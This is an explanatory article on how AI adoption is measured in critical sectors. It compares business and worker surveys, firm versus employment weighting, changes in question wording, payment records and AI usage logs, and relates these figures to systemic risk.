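# How far AI has spread in finance, healthcare, government and defense, and what the figures say about systemic risk

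## What is being counted when a sector is said to have adopted AI?

AI adoption is the use of artificial intelligence by firms, workers and public bodies. Banks use AI to score loan applications and catch card fraud, hospitals to read scans and draft clinical notes, government agencies to sort claims, and armed forces to search satellite images. Statistical offices, central banks, universities and AI companies all publish figures on adoption, but these differ widely. *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (Goldschlag, 2026), an essay for the think tank Economic Innovation Group, found estimates from 9% to 78% for the share of US businesses that used AI in 2025. Much of that range arises because the sources count different things as adoption.

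The spread matters in finance, healthcare, civil government and defense because so many people depend on these sectors every day. A supervisor would like to know when a sector relies on AI so heavily that problems with the AI would affect everyone. Usually the supervisor has only an adoption rate, which is the share of firms, workers or organizations that report or show any use of AI in a stated period. That rate counts users who could easily do without AI together with those who could not.

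### From capability to reliance

Five different facts about an organization and an AI system all pass for adoption in ordinary talk.

| Step | What is true | Which method observes it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI could do the task | Exposure studies |
| Access | A worker has a tool that would do it | Spending records, partly |
| Any use | Someone has used the tool at least once | Surveys, usage logs |
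| Regular use | People use it often, for a good part of the work | Usage logs, and surveys that ask about days or hours |
| Reliance | The service stops, or becomes unsafe, without it | None of these |

Exposure studies estimate what share of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Spending records, such as card payments and invoices, show that someone in a firm has paid for a tool, but they don't distinguish an unused license from one in constant use unless the supplier charges by the amount of text processed. Surveys mostly measure whether AI is used at all. Usage logs, which are AI companies' own records of conversations and of calls from customers' software, record both light and heavy use, but each company's logs cover only its own products.

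All four leave out reliance, which depends on what would happen if the AI went away. A record of what people did while it was working can't show that.

The steps also don't have to come in order. An organization can rely on AI it doesn't know it has.

### One hospital, four methods

Five years ago, a hypothetical hospital with 3,000 employees bought patient-records software that happens to include a model for spotting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model scores every patient every few minutes and pages a nurse when a score climbs. Nobody on the wards calls it AI. About a third of the doctors also draft letters with a chatbot, using their own phones and accounts, without telling the IT department. The hospital has never bought anything from an AI company.

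The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) asks firms about AI use every two weeks. If it reaches someone in a hospital's finance office who knows of no AI there and answers "no", the survey counts the hospital as a non-adopter. That person could also answer "do not know", as about one respondent in ten did in late 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note by a member of the Federal Reserve Board's staff.

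Even when surveys are the only method used, whether the hospital counts as an adopter depends on who answers. One of the doctors who draft letters with AI could answer yes to the worker survey question "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The chief executive might also answer yes to an executive survey if it listed "data processing using machine learning" as an example and the executive remembered that the sepsis alerts work that way. Allen reproduces both wordings from surveys that policymakers use. Goldschlag makes the general point that workers may not realize that specialized software contains AI, which lowers the adoption rates found in surveys.

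The hospital's payment records show a large yearly payment to its records vendor and none to an AI company, so it again counts as a non-adopter. If one department head buys a $20 chatbot subscription with a hospital card, the hospital counts as an adopter the next month, even though nothing on the wards has changed.

The chatbot company's logs contain the doctors' conversations, and an analyst sorting them by task would classify them as medical correspondence, which would raise healthcare use in the company's statistics. But the statistics wouldn't identify the hospital, because the doctors used personal accounts. Goldschlag thinks AI companies probably lack the information needed to link usage even to industries, and identifying the employer is harder still. The sepsis model doesn't appear in the logs either, because it runs inside another company's software.

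An exposure study would leave all of this out and score the hospital by its staff's job titles. Billing clerks and medical secretaries score high, porters score low, and the hospital's overall score falls in between. That score would be the same if the board had banned AI.

If the sepsis model goes down one night, patients are about as safe as before, provided the nurses still take the readings and can work out a risk score by hand. Patients are less safe if the hospital has cut its night staff because the alerts were so good. Losing the chatbot would mean slower letters. The worker survey and the usage logs count the chatbot but mostly miss the sepsis model, the one system whose failure could kill somebody.

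### Two averages from the same answers

Suppose every firm in a sector knew the truth and told it. There would still be more than one adoption rate. Let $a_i$ be 1 if firm $i$ uses AI and 0 if it doesn't, and give each firm a weight $w_i$. Then

$$\text{adoption rate} = \frac{\sum_i w_i a_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Setting every weight $w_i$ to 1 gives a firm-weighted rate. Each firm counts once, so small firms dominate. Setting $w_i$ to the firm's number of employees gives an employment-weighted rate, which large firms dominate.

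American firms vary so much in size that weighting by employment instead of by firm can triple the measured adoption rate. By Allen's figures, firms with fewer than 50 employees are 95% of all firms and have 26.6% of the jobs, while firms with 250 or more are 0.9% of firms and have 56.2% of the jobs. As a hypothetical example, if 15% of the firms with fewer than 50 employees, 80% of those with 250 or more, and 40% of those in between had adopted AI, the firm-weighted rate would be about 17% and the employment-weighted rate would be 56%.

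The gap between actual survey figures is wider than that. BTOS gave a firm-weighted rate of about 18% in December 2025. A month earlier, the Survey of Business Uncertainty, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's survey of executives, gave an employment-weighted rate of about 78%. The weighting can get lost when the figure is cited. Goldschlag lists the 78% as a share of firms, but Allen states that it approximates the share of the labor force working at firms that have adopted AI.

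Weighting directly explains little of this gap. The Atlanta Fed's rate is still 69.4% when it counts each firm in its sample once. The sample already leans toward bigger firms (38% of respondents had fewer than 50 employees, compared with 95% of firms in the country), so weighting changes the rate little. The other 51 points come from differences in the firms surveyed and the questions asked. For instance, the Atlanta Fed's list of AI technologies included robotics and autonomous vehicles.

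An employment-weighted rate also counts workers who don't use AI themselves, as long as their employer does. A bank with 100,000 staff and one machine-learning team adds all 100,000 to the count. Allen treats the 78% as an upper bound on access to AI tools at work. The Real-Time Population Survey, which asks workers directly, found that about 41% used generative AI for their jobs in the same month.

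Neither average really suits a critical sector. If a handful of banks handle most of a country's payments, it is more useful to weight each bank by its share of payments. Hospitals might be weighted by emergency admissions, but the usual surveys don't use weights like these.

### How much, and what kind

Intensity is how much AI users use it, measured in hours, tasks, money or tokens (the fragments of text that AI companies count to measure use of their models). It can differ greatly from what the adoption rate suggests. In the same November 2025 worker survey, 35% of workers had used generative AI on the job at least once in the previous week, but only 12% had used it every day. Among the executives in the Atlanta survey, the most common answer was up to one hour a week. An adoption rate also can't rise above 100%, so once every bank uses AI for something, the rate stays the same even if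 the banks go on to hand over half their work to AI.

Adoption figures also depend on which kind of AI is counted. Generative AI produces text, code or images, usually in response to a prompt. Older predictive models take in a record and produce a number or a label, such as a credit score, a fraud flag or a sepsis alert. Banks and hospitals had predictive models long before ChatGPT, and many of these run without a person reviewing each case. A person normally reads a chatbot's draft before it is used, although this difference is shrinking as companies let generative models act on their own as agents. A survey about generative AI leaves out the predictive models. In the Atlanta survey, the employment-weighted adoption rate was 78% for any AI but 54% for large language models, the kind behind chatbots.

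The White House's executive order of September 29, 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directs US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in new documents. The legal definition has not changed, as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* (2026), but the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new one.

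That definition is broad enough to include an automated credit score. The law firm Wiley summarizes it in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) as a machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" toward objectives that people have set. A federal agency that lists its AI under this definition and a pollster who asks about ChatGPT are therefore counting overlapping but quite different sets of things.

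### Critical sectors and industry codes

Since 2001, US law has defined critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their loss would have "a debilitating impact" on national security, the economy, or public health or safety (Congressional Research Service, *Critical Infrastructure*, 2026). The government sorts these into 16 sectors. WaterISAC, the water industry's security network, reported in 2024 that a presidential memorandum had reaffirmed the list. It includes financial services, healthcare and public health, government services and facilities, and the defense industrial base (the companies that design and make what the armed forces use), as well as energy, water and communications.

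The list is based on what would happen if something failed, whereas statistical agencies sort businesses by what they produce. Sorting by product makes sense for measuring output but is awkward here. "Health care and social assistance" includes both hospitals and child day care. Drug makers count as manufacturing, even though hospitals can't do without their products, and life-science research firms count as professional services. Allen suggests that leaving out these two kinds of company, which are probably heavy users of AI, may partly explain why healthcare trails finance in the AI figures.

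Defense is harder to isolate because no single industry code covers the companies that supply the armed forces. Makers of missiles and warships count as manufacturers, in the same broad category as commercial bakeries, while many of the military's software contractors count as professional services. A published adoption rate for "manufacturing" therefore can't stand in for a rate among defense suppliers.

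BTOS covers businesses with employees, so it leaves out government, including federal departments, state tax offices and the armed services themselves. This is a large omission, as Allen notes that state and local government is among the five biggest sectors of the US economy by both output and employment. Of the four critical sectors, only finance matches a statistical industry reasonably well, and even there the cloud companies that run the banks' computers are classified in another industry.

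### Systemic risk and thresholds

The usual definition of systemic risk comes from finance. In 2009, after the banking crisis, the International Monetary Fund, the Financial Stability Board (which coordinates financial regulators across countries) and the Bank for International Settlements (a bank for central banks) gave the G20 governments a joint definition. They defined systemic risk as a risk of disruption to financial services that arises from damage to all or part of the financial system and could seriously harm the real economy, meaning production and jobs outside finance.

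As in financial services, a failure in emergency care, benefit payments or the supply of munitions is systemic when it spreads so widely that the sector can no longer provide its essential service. One hospital losing its sepsis model for a night is not systemic, even if a patient dies. The failure could be systemic if a records vendor had installed the same model in a third of the country's hospitals and sent them all a faulty update on the same morning. Census Bureau adoption figures might not show this risk, because every one of those hospitals could have reported that it doesn't use AI.

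A systemic-risk threshold can be empirical or legal. An empirical threshold is the value of some measure above which the danger is supposed to be markedly higher, and someone has to estimate it from data on failures, with a margin of error. A legal threshold is the value above which the law imposes extra duties. Legislators choose that value and may base it on evidence, but they may also pick a round number that is easy to check.

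In 2018 the US Congress raised the size at which banks automatically face the Federal Reserve's stricter rules from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. This did not immediately change the likelihood that a bank with $150 billion would fail. A legislature could likewise pass a law imposing duties once 50% of hospitals use AI. To show that 50% is an empirical threshold, researchers would need to compare sectors or countries above and below 50%, using the same definition of "use", and find that AI failures spread further in those above it.

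## How do surveys measure AI use, and why do their answers differ so much?

Near the end of 2025, three American surveys put AI use at 18% of firms, 41% of workers and 78% of firms when weighted by employment. Allen recounts that Crane, Green and Soto also found wide gaps when they compared 16 surveys of AI use at work in mid-2024, with rates from about 5% to 40%. Allen thinks the late-2025 gap arose mainly because the surveys sampled different mixes of firms, and because some counted firms while others counted people. Allen ranks question wording, respondents' knowledge and the wish to look modern as less important. A rough test using the published figures suggests that the mix of firms explains between a quarter and a little over half of the gap between the two firm surveys, which leaves a lot for the other causes.

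### The five surveys

The Census Bureau sends BTOS to about 1.2 million businesses with employees, split into six panels of about 200,000. A different panel gets the form every two weeks, so each firm sees it once every 12 weeks. In late 2025 about 20,000 firms answered each time, or roughly one in ten. The bureau doesn't specify who in the firm should fill in the form. For most of the past year the core question was "did this business use Artificial Intelligence (AI) in any of its business functions?", with the last two weeks as the period, and firms could answer yes, no or "do not know". The consultancy Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tabulates the results, which rose from 17.3% of firms in mid-November 2025 to 25.0% in the two weeks to November 1, 2026. (Payment records point higher: more than half of businesses paid for AI in September 2026, according to the Ramp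 index in the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026).)

The Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty (SBU) is a monthly survey of executives. In November 2025, 1,032 executives reported which of seven kinds of AI technology their firms used, from text generation to robotics. As of April 2026, no other month's survey had included questions about AI.

The same American answers also appear in *Firm Data on AI*, for which Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) worked with central banks to put the same questions to senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. Most respondents were chief executives, finance chiefs or senior finance managers. On average across the four countries, 69% of firms used AI. The SBU's unweighted American rate of 69.4% is close to this only by coincidence.

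The Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), an online survey of American adults, asks workers instead. Its quarterly AI questions usually draw 5,000 to 6,000 responses. People read a short definition of generative AI, with ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples, then say whether they use it for their job. The question doesn't specify a time period. In January and February 2026, the economists who run the RPS fielded a version in the US and six European countries, with about 3,000 respondents in each. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 43% of American workers and 32% of European workers said they used generative AI for their job.

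A commercial firm recruits those respondents online, so they might be keener on technology than most people. The economists weight the answers to match each country's workforce on demographic traits, but weighting can't correct for interest in technology. Reassuringly, ChatGPT use in the RPS is close to the rate in a survey that sampled home addresses and included people without internet access. Bick and colleagues treat their adoption rates as a lower bound because people may not notice AI inside a search engine or other software.

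Workers who say they use AI may also use it very little. Bick and colleagues asked users how many days they had used AI in the past week and roughly how long they used it each day, in bands such as 15 to 60 minutes. Using a typical value for each band, they estimate that Americans spent 5.2% of all working hours using generative AI, including the hours of the 57% of workers who don't use it.

The European Union's yearly survey of technology use in enterprises has the strictest rule about who answers. The respondent should be a decision-maker with major responsibility for IT (in small firms, the owner or managing director), not someone who only does the accounts. The 2025 round went to 157,000 firms with at least ten employees. Respondents answer the question "Does your enterprise use any of the following AI technologies?" for a list of eight, from text mining to autonomous robots. In early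 2025, 20% of EU firms used at least one, up from 14% a year earlier and 8% in 2021. Part of the latest rise may be due to the addition that year of the eighth item, AI that generates pictures, video or sound. The survey leaves out public services, and the EU results that Bick and colleagues use also leave out financial firms, so those results cover neither government nor finance.

| Survey | Who answers | How the answers are averaged | Newest economy-wide result |
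|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS | Anyone at the firm | Firm-weighted | 25.0% of US firms, October 19 to November 1, 2026 |
| SBU | Executives | Employment-weighted | 78% of US employment, November 2025 |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Executives in four countries | Employment-weighted | 69%, November 2025 to January 2026 |
| RPS, international version | Workers | By worker, matched to the workforce | 43% of US workers, January to February 2026 |
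| EU enterprise survey | IT decision-makers | Firm-weighted, ten or more employees | 20% of EU firms, early 2025 |

Comparing the rows of this table can mislead. In early 2025, when both firm surveys included a question about using AI to produce goods or services, American firms led European firms by 7% to 4%. American workers also lead European workers, by 11 points. Yet European firms appear to be ahead if the EU's 20% from early 2025 is compared with BTOS's 17% for American firms in November 2025.

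### How much of the gap is firm size?

The simplest test of Allen's view is to average one survey's answers both ways. Census researchers did this with extra AI questions they added to BTOS in the winter of 2025–26. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney et al., 2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI in a business function, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Switching the weights therefore accounts for 14 of the 60 percentage points between BTOS and the SBU.

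The calculation can be repeated with newer figures. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the software developer Willison (2026) averaged the BTOS rates for each size of firm over the six surveys up to October 4, 2026. The rates for the four smallest size groups were all between 21% and 24%, with a simple average of 22.6%. The table below combines these rates with Allen's figures for the shares of American firms and jobs in each group.

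| Employees | Firms using AI | Share of firms | Points added to firm-weighted rate | Share of jobs | Points added to employment-weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 22.6% | 95.0% | 21.5 | 26.6% | 6.0 |
| 50–99 | 27.9% | 2.6% | 0.7 | 7.6% | 2.1 |
| 100–249 | 33.5% | 1.5% | 0.5 | 9.7% | 3.2 |
| 250 or more | 40.7% | 0.9% | 0.4 | 56.2% | 22.9 |
| Total | | | 23.1 | | 34.2 |

So the same answers show that 23% of firms use AI and that those firms have 34% of the jobs. The first figure agrees with the published national rate, which averaged 23.3% over those six surveys. The second is probably a little low because, within the top group, a firm with 300 employees counts as much as one with 300,000. Bonney and colleagues found much higher use among very large firms, at 50% to 60% in knowledge-intensive sectors such as information.

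The two averages can also grow at different speeds. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the headline BTOS rate stayed between 17% and 20%. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), use grew over those months among firms with at least 20 employees but didn't change significantly among smaller ones. Little of that growth appeared in the headline rate because most firms are small.

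But large firms alone can't explain the gap with the SBU. Even if every firm with 250 or more employees used AI and the others stayed at their October rates, the employment-weighted figure would be about 68%, still ten points below what the executives reported a year earlier. Smaller firms must also have answered the two surveys differently.

Starting from the executives' answers gives firm size a larger role. Firms with 100 or more employees made up 46.9% of the SBU's sample, compared with 2.4% of American firms. Suppose that all of them used AI. For the unweighted rate to come out at 69.4%, about 42% of the smaller firms in the sample must have used it too:

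$$\frac{69.4 - 46.9}{53.1} \approx 42\%$$

Weighting large and small firms by their true shares of all American firms lowers the executives' rate to about 44%. This assumes that rates don't vary much among firms with fewer than 100 employees, and Allen finds fairly similar rates in the SBU's two smallest size groups. The 44% is a minimum, because if some large firms didn't use AI, more small ones must have.

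On the second calculation, the mix of firms could explain up to 34 of the 60 points, so Allen is right that it matters a great deal. The remaining gap between firms of similar size is at least 26 points on this calculation and 46 on the first.

### What happened when the Census Bureau changed the question

From September 2023, the Census Bureau's BTOS asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". In November 2025, the bureau broadened the question to cover AI use "in any of its business functions" and kept the same examples of AI. The change allows a comparison of answers before and after, although it wasn't designed as a test.

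The measured rate rose from about 10% to 17% when the wording changed, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), a blog post by the economists who wrote *Mind the Gap*. This wasn't a perfect experiment, because a government shutdown had interrupted the surveys and the supplement with its many extra AI questions began at the same time. But real growth can't have contributed much, since the rate under the old wording had risen by 3.9 points in a year, or less than half a point in six weeks. The new wording added about as much at once as growth did over the next eleven months.

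The jump also varied by industry. By Allen's figures, the rate for manufacturers rose by 7.5 points, to more than two and a half times its old level. Professional services firms, such as lawyers and consultants, started much higher, and their rate rose by less than half. This makes sense because a factory may use plenty of AI in its marketing office but none on the production line, while a consultant who drafts reports with a chatbot is using AI to produce the service. Many professional services firms would therefore have said yes to the old question.

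### The projection that came out at 34%

Bick and colleagues used European survey data to estimate what a broader question would have found in early 2025, when BTOS still asked the narrow one. The EU survey records both whether a firm uses AI for any purpose and whether it uses AI for production. Across European countries, the two rates are closely correlated (0.86), and the first is on average five times the second. In early 2025, 7% of American firms used AI in producing goods or services. Based on the European pattern, Bick and colleagues projected that 34% used it for some purpose.

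The new question produced half the projected figure. The gap is even wider if the projection starts from the 10% that the old question gave by October 2025, because the projected figure would then be 45.4%. A year later, with AI use still growing, the BTOS figure had reached only 25%.

Of the two explanations the St. Louis Fed post considers for the gap between EU and US figures, the difference in question wording is better supported. The EU survey lists eight technologies, while BTOS asks one general question with a few examples. The EU survey also excludes firms with fewer than ten employees, but excluding them from BTOS makes little difference. *Mind the Gap* adds that the EU survey goes to someone who knows about the firm's IT and asks about current use, whereas BTOS asks only about the last two weeks.

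The 34% was therefore an estimate of how American firms would answer the European questionnaire. The new BTOS question is different and probably stricter, so the 17% doesn't prove the estimate wrong. But it shows that broadening one phrase wasn't enough to make the two surveys comparable.

The projection may also count some uses twice. European firms that use AI can tick separate boxes for marketing, logistics, accounting and other functions, so those uses stay out of the "production" box. The old BTOS question had no separate boxes. If some American firms counted marketing copy or bookkeeping as part of producing a service, the 7% already included those uses, and scaling it up by the European ratio would add them again. Bick and colleagues think the Census Bureau's own testing supports the narrow reading of the old question. But the American rate rose by a factor of 1.7, where the European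 pattern implied about five, and a broad reading by at least some firms would help explain the difference.

### Lists find more users

Workers' answers also depend on how the question is put. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) describes a household survey from March 2026 that asked about 11 tasks, such as writing, coding and searching for technical help. About 55% of workers had used AI at work for at least one of them. A month or two earlier, the international RPS had asked a single yes-or-no question and found 43%. A list of tasks can remind people of uses they would otherwise forget, but it can't explain the whole 12-point difference, because the Census survey also defined AI more broadly, with machine learning among its examples.

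Offering respondents a scale of frequencies seems to have a similar effect. In November 2025 the research organization NORC asked 1,090 adults how often they used AI. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that 45% never used it for work, which means about 55% used it at least occasionally. The RPS found 41% in the same month. The relative gap was wider for daily use, at 23% in the NORC poll and 12% in the RPS. Allen cites a mid-2025 Gallup survey that found only 8%.

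These differences of 12 to 14 points are about as large as the effect of switching BTOS to employment weights. Respondents were reporting their own AI use, so the differences can't come from not knowing what the rest of the firm is doing.

### The switch to "Super Intelligence"

The second change of wording followed the executive order of September 2026 that renamed AI. The Census Bureau altered the BTOS form for responses collected from October 19, and the question now reads "did this business use Super Intelligence or SI", with a note in brackets that this is the former Artificial Intelligence. The bureau also changed the examples from machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition to business uses such as "SI-powered forecasting or pricing" and generative SI for marketing, product design or coding.

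The yes rate changed little when the wording did, from 24.6% in the last survey with the old wording to 24.2% and 25.0% in the first two with the new. But a different panel of firms answered each time, so it is better to compare each panel with its own answers from 12 weeks earlier. In Kent Applied's table, the rate rose by 2.4 points for the first panel to see the new wording and by 2.6 points for the second. For the four panels before them, which saw "Artificial Intelligence" both times, it rose by between 2.1 and 3.2 points. So the yes rate kept growing at about the same pace through the change.

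The wording change may have raised the share of businesses answering "do not know". After the change, 13.9% gave that answer, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026). Allen gives 10% to 11% for late 2025. In health care and social assistance, subtracting the yes and no answers in the last survey with the old wording leaves about 9% for "do not know". Since the yes rate stayed on its usual path, the additional uncertain firms seem to be mostly ones that would otherwise have said no.

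IBTimes UK notes that nobody has established a link between the new name and respondents' uncertainty, though an office manager who knows that the firm doesn't use AI could be less sure about "Super Intelligence." The examples changed along with the name, so either could have puzzled people. "SI-powered data analysis" might make a respondent wonder about the accounting software in a way that "voice recognition" did not. The 10% to 11% figure is also almost a year old, and uncertainty may have grown since then as software companies built AI into more of their products. The bureau could have measured the effect of the new wording directly by giving half of a panel the old wording and half the new, but it gave everyone the new form at once.

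### More workers use AI than BTOS can account for

The share of workers who use AI should never be higher than the share who work at firms where somebody uses it. Let firm $i$ have $n_i$ employees, let $s_i$ be the share of them who use AI at work, and let $a_i$ be 1 if anyone there does and 0 otherwise. Since $s_i$ can't exceed $a_i$,

$$\frac{\sum_i n_i s_i}{\sum_i n_i} \le \frac{\sum_i n_i a_i}{\sum_i n_i}$$

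The left side is the share of workers who use AI, and the right side is the share of firms that use it, weighted by employment. The two would be equal only if every employee of every adopting firm used AI. Allen, following Crane, Green and Soto, gives the same explanation for why the SBU's 54% for large language models is higher than the RPS's 41% for generative AI.

BTOS fails this test. In late 2025 the left side was 41%, or 35% counting only use in the past week, while the employment-weighted BTOS rate on the right was 32%. The RPS includes government employees and BTOS doesn't, but those employees would have to use AI far more than everyone else to account for the difference. The RPS could also be too high, but the other worker surveys gave even higher figures. The most likely explanation is that many firms told the Census Bureau they didn't use AI while some of their staff were using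 it.

Bonney and colleagues found signs of this. In response to a separate question in their supplement, 23% of firms said their workers used AI in their tasks, compared with 18% that reported using it in a business function. Weighted by employment, the figures were 41% and 32%. Some firms had workers who used AI without the firm having formally adopted it, while others had adopted AI but had no workers using it for tasks. Asking about workers raised the employment-weighted figure by a net 9 points, which is barely enough to satisfy the inequality. Even the higher figure would mean that nearly everyone uses AI at firms with any AI use, which can't be right.

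The narrow BTOS question helps explain why the main American firm rate was only 7% in early 2025. The St. Louis Fed economists go further and call the old mismatch between firms' and workers' rates "mostly illusory", a product of that question. But their view relies on the 34% projection, and the new wording reduced the mismatch by less than that projection implies.

Some of the missing use may be unapproved. Early surveys found that many employees used AI without the knowledge or approval of managers or the IT department. Allen doubts that this still explains the differences between surveys, because executives themselves now report such high rates. That argument is fair for the SBU but doesn't apply to BTOS, where the respondent may not be an executive and may read "did this business use" as a question about official policy.

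Some respondents don't know whether their firm uses AI, but this can explain only part of the difference. If every firm that answered "do not know" in late 2025 had in fact used AI, the BTOS rate would have been about 29% instead of 18%. For the true rate to be higher still, some firms that used AI must have answered no. Some must have done so, but respondents in general don't seem to answer carelessly. In the winter supplement, firms' answers implied that 22% would be using AI within six months, and the rate in early summer was 21% to 22%.

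### Are the executives too high?

Yotzov and colleagues argue that senior executives have the best view of what their firms are doing, so the high figures would be more accurate. This can be checked in Germany, where executives put AI use at 65% of firms and the EU survey found 26%. The two questionnaires list similar technologies, and the EU form goes to people in charge of IT, who should know at least as much about software as a finance chief. Bick and colleagues compared the German answers one technology at a time and found large gaps in every matching category.

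So at least in Germany, neither the list of technologies nor the respondents' knowledge explains much of the difference. Employment weighting explains some of it, as does the preference for larger firms if the German sample resembles the American one. Bick and colleagues also note that the executive survey asks people about their own AI use before it asks about their firm's. A chief executive who has just reported using a chatbot for an hour a week may well count that as the firm using AI, and the question's wording doesn't clearly rule this out. The effect could be large, since more than two thirds of the executives used AI in a typical week, for an average of 1.5 hours.

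The effect of wanting to look modern is harder to establish. Allen suggests that the pressure on respondents may have reversed. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, companies were worried about leaking data, so people had reason to keep quiet about using it. Now senior managers may feel pressure to show that they are using AI to save money. Allen's evidence is that executives expect more from AI than their employees do. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, executives predicted that AI would cut jobs at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while American employees predicted a rise of 0.5%. But those are forecasts, and people who are too optimistic about what AI will do by 2028 can still accurately report which software they used this week.

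More than 90% of the same executives said that AI had made no difference to employment at their firms over the previous three years, and 89% said the same of productivity. Those answers don't fit well with a strong urge to impress, although a claim about productivity might invite questions that ticking a box for "text generation" would not. Bick and colleagues suggest removing the question about personal use and reweighting the sample to match the real mix of firm sizes, which would show how much of the 78% depends on each.

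## What do spending records, job advertisements and usage logs add?

Spending records and usage logs don't depend on what survey respondents know or choose to report. A payment to an AI company leaves a record even if nobody at the firm remembers using AI. But companies keep these records to run their own businesses, so each set covers only one company's customers, who weren't selected to represent a country or a sector.

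### From a card payment to an adoption rate

The expense-management company Ramp handles card payments and bills for more than 85,000 American businesses. Customers upload receipts and invoices, and Ramp's software reads each line to identify what they bought. Card networks assign each merchant a category code, but *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), a study based on Ramp's data, explains that these codes can't identify merchants consistently, so Ramp keeps its own merchant database. According to TechInformed, Ramp's AI category includes chatbot and coding subscriptions, tokens bought through an API, and rented computing power.

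Ramp counts a business as an adopter in any month in which it finds at least one such payment. The Ramp AI Index is the share of businesses in the sample that are adopters. The rate is firm-weighted, so a dentist with one $20 subscription counts as much as a company that spends millions.

In September 2026 the index stood at 55.9%, up 12.1 points in a year. BTOS put AI use that month at about 24% of firms, some 32 points lower. A later update from Ramp Economics Lab, the company's research arm, gives an index figure of 56.8%.

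Ramp's customers are larger than most American firms, but size explains little of this gap. Among Ramp customers with 1 to 24 employees, 50.0% paid for AI, only six points below the index for all customers. The mix of industries doesn't explain the gap either. Even Ramp's lowest published sector rate, 33.0% for hotels and restaurants, is above the BTOS rate for the whole economy.

So the gap must come mostly from differences between firms of similar size and industry, or from recording payments rather than asking firms questions. Ramp describes its customers as "high-growth, fast-moving, tech-forward businesses", although software startups are less than a tenth of them. When Ramp launched the index, it agreed that it was "a fair criticism" to say that firms choosing its software are more likely to buy AI anyway (Ramp, 2025).

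Ramp used to attribute much of the gap between its AI adoption rate and the BTOS rate to the old BTOS question, which asked about producing goods or services. In *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, Ramp welcomed the broader question, which gave a rate of 18%. Ramp's own rate for December 2025 was 46.6%, so a gap of almost 29 points remained. By March 2026, Ramp's rate was 50.4% and the BTOS rate was 18.9%, according to Ramp's *Business Spending Report* (2026).

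Asking Ramp's customers the BTOS question would show how much of the gap comes from which firms each source covers and how much from how each measures AI use. Ramp's rate is probably too high for American business as a whole, and the BTOS rate is probably too low, given how many workers report using AI.

The trend may be more reliable than the level. Both rates rose by about five points from March to September 2026. Goldschlag is more skeptical, arguing that the index can't track national trends without being reweighted to match the country's firms. Ramp also changed how it identifies AI vendors during those months, and its sample has grown quickly from about 30,000 businesses in spring 2025. If the new customers differ from the older ones, the rate can move without any firm changing what it buys. *Payrolls to Prompts* avoids this problem by following only firms that were already spending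 through Ramp in 2021.

Ramp doesn't count free tools or employees' personal accounts. It probably undercounts Google's Gemini, which many businesses get through their Google Workspace plans. The St. Louis Fed notes that Ramp also misses AI features built into other software. This omission matters most for critical sectors. A small bank, for instance, may get its fraud detection this way, and the invoice may not mention AI.

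### Job advertisements and annual reports

Some researchers infer AI adoption from job postings. Goldschlag describes a study by Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) that counted firms as adopters if they advertised for "GenAI integrator" roles. These firms then hired fewer junior staff.

Job advertisements are biased mainly toward firms that do the technical work themselves. A clinic that buys a finished product has no reason to advertise for an integrator, and a small firm may give the job to an existing employee. General hiring trends are even harder to interpret. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), also in Goldschlag's review, found that the decline in AI-exposed jobs began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so fewer advertisements for such jobs don't by themselves show that a firm has adopted AI.

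Annual reports can overstate AI use, because a company can easily mention AI without using it much. A word search treats a bank that has rebuilt its loan department around AI much like one that has only added a paragraph about AI risks. Listed companies may also mention AI to impress investors. Government departments and charitable hospitals don't file such reports with a stock-market regulator, so filings are of little use for measuring a whole critical sector.

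### How Anthropic turns conversations into tasks

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes statistics on their use in its Economic Index. For the report *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) sampled 1 million conversations from one week in February 2026. They came from Claude.ai, its chat product, and its first-party API, which customers' software uses to call Claude directly. Anthropic treats Claude.ai as consumer use and the API as mostly business use.

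Anthropic has Claude answer set questions about anonymized transcripts and publishes only aggregate results, to avoid exposing what any one person wrote. The questions include whether the conversation was for work, how much the user left to Claude and whether Claude succeeded.

Claude also matches each conversation to a task in O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of what people in each occupation do. One such task is modifying software to correct errors. Adding up the tasks gives each group of occupations' share of conversations. The match depends only on the work requested, so a retired teacher repairing a homemade app can count toward the computer occupations.

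Another classification separates automation from augmentation. A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over a task with little further discussion, or mainly gives feedback for Claude to act on. It counts as augmentation if the user works through several versions with Claude, asks Claude to check something or tries to learn.

Over six months, API traffic became more concentrated in a few tasks, while chat traffic became less so.

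| Share of usage in the ten most common tasks | August 2025 | November 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-party API | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| Claude.ai | 23% | 24% | 19% |

*Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that computer and mathematical tasks were the leading use of the API, making up 46% of records in November 2025. Correcting software errors alone made up one in ten records. Office and administrative support made up 13%.

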